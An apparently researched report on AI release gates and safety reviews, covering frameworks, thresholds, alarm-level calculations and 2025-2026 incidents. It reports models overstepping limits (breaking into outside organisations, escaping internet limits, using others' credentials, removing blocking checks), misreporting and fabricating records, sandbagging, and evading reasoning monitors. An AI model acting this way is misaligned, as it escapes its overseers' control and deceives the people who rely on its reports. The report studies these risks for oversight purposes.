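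Meta reportedly planned to keep its product reviews but remove most of the human reviewers. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported on internal documents about Meta's pre-launch checks for privacy and social harm. Meta intended to automate 90% of these checks, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection checks using AI*. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements, according to OPB's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025). The team itself would verify that it had met the requirements before launch. Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods.

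Meta replied that people would still handle complex cases, that it was automating only low-risk decisions, and that products in the European Union would keep a separate process. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that NPR's story contained "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and that the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews.

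Meta can't drop these checks altogether, because a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, requires it to review product updates for privacy. TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec* also quotes Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, who thought a company that wants both speed and quality would need to use more AI in the process and have people check its work.

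Harbath's point about volume is reasonable, and Microsoft also uses a questionnaire to sort its cases. But Meta's answer depends on somebody correctly recognising which cases are low-risk. If the database agent's team described the removal of the approval prompt as a change to an existing setting, an automated system could clear it in seconds without the human experts seeing it. The documents describe Meta's plans and don't show how well the automated reviews worked.

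### What separated reviews that changed something

Whether a review changes a project seems to depend most on whether the reviewers control something the team wants. Stanford could hold up funding, NeurIPS could refuse publication, and Microsoft's reviewers could issue requirements before launch. Google's outside council had no such control. The Indian case fits this explanation less well, because the joint board was supposed to review models before release. If The New Yorker's account is right, Microsoft could still give users the model without the board's agreement.

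For the database agent, the company could use a technical control, with someone outside the product team holding the login key for write access and releasing it only after the panel approved its use. The agent would then be unable to write to the database without approval, even if the team called the first deployment a test.

Early reviews can change more, but late ones can still help. Stanford's panel could influence a study before it began, while NeurIPS could mostly ask for new wording or the removal of data. Microsoft's case studies involve defaults, filters and approval prompts, which a team can still change fairly late. For example, even a review shortly before launch could lead the team to restore the database agent's approval prompt.

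The evidence that independence makes reviewers more effective is weaker than one might expect. Microsoft's reviewers work for Microsoft, and Stanford's panellists were colleagues of the researchers they reviewed, but both groups can point to changes. Google's outsiders were the most independent and changed nothing. Independence probably matters more when reviewers want to refuse a release than when they want to improve one, because a refusal costs the company more. But there is hardly any evidence on refusals. Stanford's panel refused nobody in its first year, and Microsoft's published case studies are about products that went ahead.

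Without a published record, a bypass can stay hidden for years. More than three years passed between the Indian test and the report that the board hadn't cleared it. Publication doesn't by itself make a product safer, and it also distorts comparisons between companies. Microsoft looks effective partly because it publishes case studies, and it chooses which ones. Another company's reviewers may have blocked several dangerous products without telling anyone, and outsiders couldn't tell them apart from reviewers who had done nothing.

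## How a safety milestone gates a release

The panel in the invented case approved the database agent on conditions, such as a recovery bin for deleted records. Those conditions protect people only if the delete function stays off until someone has checked that the company met them. A gate enforces this by letting a model move to the next stage only if there is evidence that its safeguards match its measured capability.

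Under this rule a company may build as capable a model as it likes, but it owes more protection as the model's abilities grow.

### The four parts of a gate

A gate needs a threshold, a test, a required safeguard and somebody who decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains all four. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

Each area has two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of route. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

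Safety evaluations then show whether a model has reached a threshold. The developer also has to decide in advance what to do if the results are unclear. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. It tightened its monitoring of the model without waiting for proof.

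Higher thresholds require more safeguards. For a model that reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires security against theft, protection against misuse before outsiders get the model, and protection against the model's own unintended actions before large-scale internal use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such safeguard, in which detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. A serious alarm pages the staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors.

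Specifying how well a safeguard must work is harder. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, supports the direction of the misuse safeguards but says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Without a specified level, a company can install a filter, call it robust and approve its own release.

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

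Under OpenAI's strictest rule, if a model reaches the Critical threshold, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI has since released models that it rates Critical in cybersecurity, including GPT-6.2 Astra. The rule permits this once the standard exists and the model meets it, but OpenAI writes the standard itself. The company is also rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

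None of this would stop the database agent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a wiped booking system comes nowhere near that. The company that sells the agent would have to write its own gate, perhaps like this:

| Part | Entry for the database agent |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The agent can change or delete live records without an approval prompt. |
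| Test | 2,000 trial jobs on copied databases, many with vague instructions, and a separate attempt to make the agent empty the recovery bin. |
| Required safeguard | The bin restores every deleted record in 500 out of 500 attempts, and the agent's login key cannot empty it. |
| Who decides | A safety engineer from another team, who holds the key for write access. The directors can overrule her only in writing. |

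### What twelve companies have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers. All twelve policies describe deployment safeguards, eleven describe security for model weights, and nine set capability thresholds.

Fewer companies say when they would stop. Nine state conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six state both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi. A policy that describes safeguards but no halting condition doesn't gate a release, because work can continue whether or not the safeguards are ready. METR counted what companies wrote, which is weaker evidence than what they did.

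Companies define their thresholds differently. Microsoft uses written descriptions to rate abilities from low to critical, and argues that this is more flexible while the science is young. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, rely more on benchmark scores. A score is easier to check, but it may have little to do with real harm. Microsoft's phrase "meaningful uplift", which describes how much a model helps someone make a weapon, relates more directly to harm, but honest testers could disagree about whether a model meets it.

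Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR examined, pairs "Capability Thresholds" with "Required Safeguards". One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher threshold is the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that version with version 3.0, which it built around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacks adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. METR's count may therefore overstate what Anthropic now promises. The change also weakens the gate, because whether the company stops now depends partly on its rivals, not only on the evidence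 about its model.

Laws have begun to require such policies without setting the thresholds. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. METR (2025) drew up its own framework, based partly on that law. In it, the developer compares its risk assessment results with set risk tiers, and the effectiveness of its safeguards with the measured risk. Another version from METR adds independent verification for high-stakes decisions. Somebody still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable, which is the same question the ethics reviewers faced.

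### Thresholds and safety cases

A gate triggered by capability lets a model through unless a test finds something worrying, so a model with a dangerous ability passes if the testers overlook it. If the gate requires a safety case instead, the model cannot pass until someone accepts the developer's written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

For the database agent, the main claim might be that no customer will permanently lose a record because of the agent. Four smaller claims would support it:

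- The agent rarely deletes anything outside its task.
- Deleted records stay in the recovery bin for 30 days.
- The agent cannot empty the bin.
- A customer's staff can restore records from the bin without help.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The trial jobs support the first claim but are irrelevant to the third, and a reviewer who sees the list will probably notice that nobody has tested the third. In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted the backups together with the database. A capability test alone could easily miss this gap because it measures what the agent does, not whether the protection around it works.

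Safety cases are expensive. The people who write them usually want the release to go ahead, so they may search for evidence that supports their argument and stop when they have enough. A well-written case can also be wrong in a way that neither its author nor its reviewer thought of.

AI developers are still learning to write safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges with each level of capability.

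The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the practices OpenAI proposed. Developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block further work if that rate exceeds a set limit. They would keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, and a monitoring system would automatically pause a run before it does harm. These guidelines cover training, not deployment, so a developer couldn't use them to decide when to release a database agent.

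The two kinds of gate work best together. A capability threshold takes little effort to apply and can screen out the many updates that need no special treatment. Developers can then prepare a safety case only for releases that cross the threshold.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as risks now emerge during development.

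OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) set out a three-stage process: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and the access it has.

During research, the company relies mostly on containment because it doesn't yet trust the model to behave as intended. The company thinks it is responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, in isolated environments called sandboxes. It tests the containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

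IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that in internal deployment, staff can give the model access to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure. A sealed sandbox would prevent this use, so OpenAI relies more on the model's tendency to behave as intended, other technical protections and live monitoring. It has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a command.

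Each move to a new stage removes a protection, so reviewers have to confirm that a replacement is ready. At first, the database agent works only on copies, which keeps the live data safe. As soon as it gets a login key for the live data, the recovery bin has to take over as the safeguard.

OpenAI also tests how reliably its monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A milestone based on this test is useful because it covers the safeguard as well as the model. A developer could hold back even a well-behaved model if the monitors can no longer follow what it does.

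The Safety and Security Committee is a check on OpenAI's process from outside management. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can delay a release until the company has sufficiently addressed safety concerns, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*.

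The November 2026 wording is looser than this power suggests. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, so it's unclear which decisions must go to either. To make a safety milestone binding, a company should state which decisions its staff can't make alone.

### DeepSeek's gate for publishing weights

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so the gate before publishing them should be stricter than the one before offering a hosted service. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek, known for models anyone can download, published a policy that separates these decisions. Approval to offer a model through its website or to other programs doesn't automatically permit publishing the weights, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports.

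The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek assigns each model a level in each area. Inc. Russia gives the fullest account of them:

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open models | The usual checks |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open models, but below the leading closed ones | A further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee, possibly with publication in stages |
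| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Proof of a sufficient safety margin |

A single L3 area triggers the strictest condition. If DeepSeek can't show the margin, it can delay publication, substitute another version of the model or limit some of its abilities. L3 combines the two kinds of gate, since DeepSeek must prove safety once a model reaches a capability threshold. L2 adds an ethics review to a safety gate.

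DeepSeek also plans to test candidates for publication without the protective filters of its online service, because a downloaded copy doesn't include them. This is a sensible minimum. A harder test is to deliberately retrain the model to do harm, as OpenAI did before publishing its gpt-oss weights in 2025. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed have appeared since.

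One weakness of the levels is that they compare DeepSeek's model with other companies' models. If a rival publishes stronger weights, a DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any less dangerous. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available. But if every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify. OpenAI judged gpt-oss not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, a standard that Özcan and colleagues similarly criticize as a moving target.

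DeepSeek also judges the safety margin itself. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that under the policy DeepSeek "may" withhold weights unless its analysis ends with an internally documented margin, and that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement. The article also cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Outsiders would have equally little to check if DeepSeek documented its margin only internally.

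### How early the alarm has to sound

Developers test at intervals, so a model under development can pass the dangerous level between two tests. A test can also understate what the model is able to do. The alarm level, meaning the measured result at which the developer must act, therefore has to lie below the dangerous level. A short calculation shows how far below:

alarm level = dangerous level / (2^(t/d) × g)

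Here t is the time between tests, d is the time the ability takes to double, and g is the ratio of the model's true ability to its measured ability. Suppose the developer tests every three months, the ability doubles every four months, and the true ability is 1.5 times the measured one. In three months the ability grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.68. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 2.52, and 1 divided by 2.52 is about 0.40, so the alarm must sound at about 40% of the dangerous level.

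A model that scores 39% shows why. Its true ability is already about 59% of the dangerous level, and by the next test it will have reached 98%. The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Alarm level, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|
| Tests every 3 months, doubling in 4 months, true ability 1.5 times measured | 40% |
| The same, but tests every month | 56% |
| The same, but tests every 6 months | 24% |
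| The same, but doubling in 7 months | 50% |
| The same, but true ability 3 times measured | 20% |

More frequent testing helps only up to a point. Even a developer that tested continuously would need to set the alarm at 67% if its tests missed a third of the model's ability. It could estimate how much its tests miss by retesting an older model with better tools and prompts and comparing the results.

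The calculation also assumes that work stops as soon as the alarm sounds. If training continues for two months while engineers build the safeguards, t increases by two months and the alarm level falls to 28%.

The formula requires an ability that testers can express as a number and that grows fairly steadily. The database agent gains its new ability all at once, when somebody changes its login key and it can suddenly write to the live database. No margin gives early warning of such a step, so the gate has to be on the permission itself.

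### Two kinds of mistake

A low alarm level catches more unsafe models but also stops more safe ones. In an invented example, 10% of 1,000 candidates for release are unsafe. The gate catches 80% of the unsafe ones and also stops 10% of the safe ones.

| | Stopped | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 830 releases that pass, 20 (2.4%) are unsafe. Without the gate, 10% would be unsafe, so the gate cuts the unsafe share by about three quarters. Of the 170 releases it stops, 80 (47%) are unsafe and the other 90 are safe.

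The gate may still be worthwhile. It causes 90 needless delays and prevents 80 unsafe releases, so, leaving aside the cost of testing, it does more good than harm if an unsafe release does more than 1.125 times as much damage as a needless delay. For the database agent, a delay means losing a few weeks of sales, while an unsafe release could wipe the records of many firms.

A stricter gate might catch 95% of the unsafe candidates and wrongly stop 25% of the safe ones. Only 0.7% of the releases that pass would then be unsafe, but needless delays would rise from 90 to 225. Such a gate might be reasonable before the company publishes weights but excessive before it changes a setting that it can restore in minutes.

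The share of false alarms also depends on how common unsafe candidates are. If only 2% were unsafe and the original gate worked equally well, 14% of the stopped releases would be unsafe. When six out of seven alarms are false, staff may start to treat the gate as a formality.

Real developers don't know these rates. When a gate stops a model and the company never releases it, nobody finds out for certain whether it would have done harm.

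### What weakens the tests

Testers may miss some of what a model can do unless they give it suitable tools, good instructions and enough time, a process known as elicitation. If they test the database agent with a clumsy connector, it may fail at jobs it would manage easily with a better one. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared commit to tests that draw out a model's full capabilities.

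A capable model may also detect that it is being tested, for example from artificial data or an obstacle that looks designed to tempt it, and then behave differently. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra did. He suspects that the model underperformed in some biology tests for this reason, though this is his interpretation of mixed results.

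Underperforming in a test is called sandbagging. The *Preparedness Framework* tells testers either to find a method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability, which amounts to choosing a larger g.

A model that recognises a test can look less safe in it than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about the purpose of a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. They are less reliable for showing that a model has met a fixed milestone.

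Rare failures are difficult for a simpler reason, which is that measuring them takes many test jobs. In the earlier trial, the database agent deleted the wrong records in 3 of 2,000 jobs. Suppose the team fixes the problem and the agent then completes 2,000 new jobs without a mistake. Even if the fix had done nothing, there would be about a 5% chance of that result. To show with the same confidence that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 jobs, the team would need about 30,000 jobs without a failure.

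OpenAI uses AI "auditors" to look for rare failures. The auditors repeatedly change a task to find conditions under which a model misbehaves. They have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated replacement records without telling the user. Fabricating records would be especially bad in the database agent. If the agent filled every gap with an invented booking, a test that only counted missing records would give it a perfect score.

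The alarm level can also be too high for current tests to measure reliably. METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, where length is how long a task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 it cautioned that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a developer considered a model dangerous at 40-hour tasks, the calculation above would put the alarm at about 16 hours, right at that limit. A higher danger level would put the alarm above it.

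A model can also reach a developer's highest threshold, leaving no higher one to test for. thezvi writes that this has already happened at OpenAI, whose models have reached Critical, the company's top level, in cybersecurity. According to METR, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define at least one risk tier that their model hasn't reached, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier has to write a new one.

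### Outside testers and staged access

A second group of testers, from outside the developer, can catch unsafe models that the first group missed. In the invented example, 20 unsafe models passed the gate. If the outside testers also caught 80% of unsafe models, and their mistakes were independent of the developer's, only 4 would remain, or about 0.5% of the releases that passed both tests. The outside testers would also wrongly stop another 81 safe models.

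The assumption that the two groups make independent mistakes is optimistic. If a model recognises both groups' tests, the second group may miss exactly what the first one did. Outside testers add most when their methods differ from the developer's, and the results then often disagree. In the biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI found little progress over the previous model, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. Such a disagreement is evidence that the measurement is uncertain, so the people deciding on the release need a wider margin, even though it doesn't show who is right.

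Outsiders also need access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations would assess its work from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

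Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). The restriction on conversations matters because engineers often know which test was rushed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

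Staged access can reveal failures that pre-deployment tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this happened during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

For the database agent, the panel required a month-long trial with 20 customers. At ten jobs a day each, they would produce about 6,000 jobs, three times as many as in the original trial, and the instructions would come from real people in a hurry. Any failure would affect real bookings, so the company would have to decide beforehand how many failures would send the agent back to working on copied data. Otherwise, after a month of good sales, it would be tempted to accept two lost databases.

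## What release gates did in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to which Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are meant to keep people from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them as a precaution, without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, according to CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures*. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 without them.

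Neither CNBC nor Anthropic's critics mentioned a delay. Under the gate, an unclear test result led Anthropic to add extra protection, which was fairly easy because the protection was ready. If the protection had been six months away, the company would have had a strong motive to treat the same result as a pass.

### Promises that changed before they applied

The same release also exposed a promise that Anthropic had dropped. In September 2023 the company had committed to defining the next tier, ASL-4, by the time one of its models reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the May 2025 policy didn't fully define it. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated, that it had changed how the tiers work in October 2024, and that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. The policy still lacked the detailed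 "warning sign evaluations" promised in 2023, which would test whether a model was getting close to ASL-4. Anthropic's main list of policy versions didn't mention the change, though a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

Anthropic weakened a bigger promise, its pledge to pause, in February 2026. Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the pledge does not apply when the company has no significant lead over a competitor.

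This exception reflects the worry that if the most careful company stops while others continue, a less careful one will produce the same dangerous capability a little later. Nine months after the change, Anthropic's chief executive made a broader case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also thinks a leading company can do more than a follower to improve its rivals' safety practices, though he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

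Another defence is that these policies were always drafts. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared early safety commitments to the first rough version of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. He suggested that critics should worry less about missing rigour and look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the open questions. This is a reasonable defence of most revisions, but it fits the lead exception less well, because that exception depends on how close Anthropic's rivals are, which better testing of Anthropic's own models doesn't change.

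Critics answer that a promise with such an exit hardly binds anyone. In 2025, Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. The technology blog Tech Trenches objected similarly to a separate June 2026 pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, and its *Same Song, New Ticker* repeats the verdict that this was "a pledge that never has to be kept". The promise to stop if safe AI proves impossible has a different weakness. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice in time.

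The lead exception may apply nearly always. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Whether the exception applies therefore depends almost entirely on whether a few months count as a "significant" lead, which Anthropic also decides.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

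In April 2026, two months after the policy change, Anthropic still held back a model. It announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The threshold was in effect a judgement that the model was too dangerous for the public. The main concern was cybersecurity. A model that finds security flaws can help attackers or defenders, depending on who gets to the flaws first, so a restricted release gives defenders a head start.

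Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to an October post by Amodei that Tech Trenches quotes. The public then got Fable, a version of Mythos with weaker abilities in sensitive areas.

The forum post *Proposal* argues that all large developers should copy the programme. Its writer thinks a few months of early access were enough to patch critical software, and that a public release in February or April would have gone much worse. A commenter replied that "trusted" organisations will in practice be the powerful ones and those they vouch for, so everyone else falls further behind. The commenter also thought most of the safety benefit comes from fewer people using the model. The writer answered that a developer can watch a few dozen organisations far more easily than the whole public, and could rotate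 the group. Neither side had figures on how many flaws the early users fixed, or how many of those attackers would otherwise have found.

Tech Trenches says that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, which suggests that the developer has to secure a limited release as carefully as it chooses the members.

The commenter's doubt also applies to the database agent's month with 20 customers. The month makes the later release safer if those customers report failures and the company fixes them, but it only delays the same accidents if nobody reads the reports.

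On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended one of Anthropic's models. Two days earlier, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had reported that Amodei wanted frontier models to go through rigorous testing, as cars and drugs do. He wrote that their release should be "blocked or reversed" if they failed to meet high safety standards.

The government used an export control directive against Claude Fable 5, which effectively cut off access worldwide. Sexton (2026) recounts in *Check Before Launch* that another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. There was no published threshold and no systematic finding that Fable was riskier than other models. The government had lifted the restrictions by 20 August, when Sexton's memo came out, so they lasted less than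 ten weeks. It didn't explain why it lifted them or what Anthropic had changed.

Sexton wrote the memo to argue for legally required vetting, and a stop that looks arbitrary helps his case. He also complains that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and faced no such order, but the comparison he cites is about coding, which is weak evidence of how easily users can get around either model's safeguards. His criticism of the missing criteria doesn't depend on that comparison. A company whose database agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost the agent overnight, and nobody could have told its customers what had to happen before it came back.

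The case does show that somebody other than the developer can stop a hosted model quickly, even after release.

### Models that reached outside systems during tests

Reports from July 2026 onward showed that some harm happens before any release decision. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all said that models under test had done things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some of the models broke into outside websites, so far without significant consequences, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

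KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures. On 21 July OpenAI said that its AI had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic said that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Meta reported a case on 5 August. On 18 September, and only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google admitted that its Gemini model had got into three companies in May.

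A gate at general release would not have prevented any of this. Several of the models were undergoing cybersecurity tests, which are supposed to provide evidence for such a gate. The tests therefore need their own gate, which checks before they start that the model cannot get out. For the database agent, this means confirming that the copied database is a copy and that the agent cannot reach the original from it.

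OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, in which an agent in training got past the limits on its internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. The monitoring worked, but the response was slow. Even a 15-minute alert would come too late to stop an agent like the one in the PocketOS case, which deleted a database in nine seconds.

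### GPT-6 Astra: 27 days

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. It paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet its tightened controls. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that OpenAI also stopped training Astra for just over two weeks. OpenAI says its largest planned training run resumed on 28 August, although the article, from mid-September, describes that run as still on hold.

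OpenAI rated Astra Critical at the start of September and began releasing it to a limited set of customers on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The version for ordinary users refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber functions.

How much of this the threshold caused is unclear. OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face break-in during the same weeks, and the break-in alone might have led it to pause training. The limits on cyber functions are easier to credit to the gate, because they match the risk the threshold describes.

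They cover only that risk, though. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the launch materials presented Astra as the world's best model for using a computer. It can work across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does. This kind of computer use is close to what the database agent does, and a gate for cyberattacks doesn't restrict it. Once an employee has logged a model in, it can delete the firm's bookings without exploiting an unknown security flaw.

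OpenAI also had evidence about what Astra might do without permission. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of the rollout, includes alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Mint, the institute found that, in simulations, Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers. Capability thresholds don't measure what a model does unasked.

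### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that never happened

OpenAI shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September 2026 over this kind of behaviour. It had planned to release the model in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

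In tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking the user, or used external tools when this was unsafe. It also gave false accounts of what it had and hadn't done, but it had become less prone to "model laziness", or giving up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope.

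The two aims probably conflict because an agent can treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. If a customer tells the database agent to clean up old accounts but the login key doesn't allow deletion, a persistent agent may look for another key. A less persistent one would stop and report the problem, which would have been better for the PocketOS customers.

This is the clearest case of a gate stopping a finished product on safety grounds. OpenAI based the decision on the model's behaviour in tests and gave up a launch planned for the following month. The case became less clear when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says that OpenAI had scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards.

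OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the version then on sale. In the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI found the two similar on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi thinks even equal scores mean alignment is falling behind, because the tests become more misleading as models improve and face harder challenges.

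Unreliable reporting was one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, and in this respect it was still worse in GPT-6.2 than in the previously released model. OpenAI may have reduced the fault enough to meet the same standard, or it may have accepted more of it the second time. Jain described the standard in words but gave no number, so nobody outside the company can tell which happened.

For the database agent, the company could avoid this doubt by writing the number down first. It might require that the agent's report match the log in at least 499 of 500 jobs. If a later version passed with 490, everyone would know that the company had lowered the requirement.

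### Anthropic's holds in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down at three stages, which some reports conflated. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week release delay, but the passage it quotes from Amodei's essay gives no length for that delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, applies the six weeks to pretraining and treats the release delay separately.

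| Stage | What Anthropic did | Reason | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, at least six weeks | To protect the weights from theft and improve alignment | When Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
| Internal deployment | Limited its own staff's use of a frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | No date or test given |
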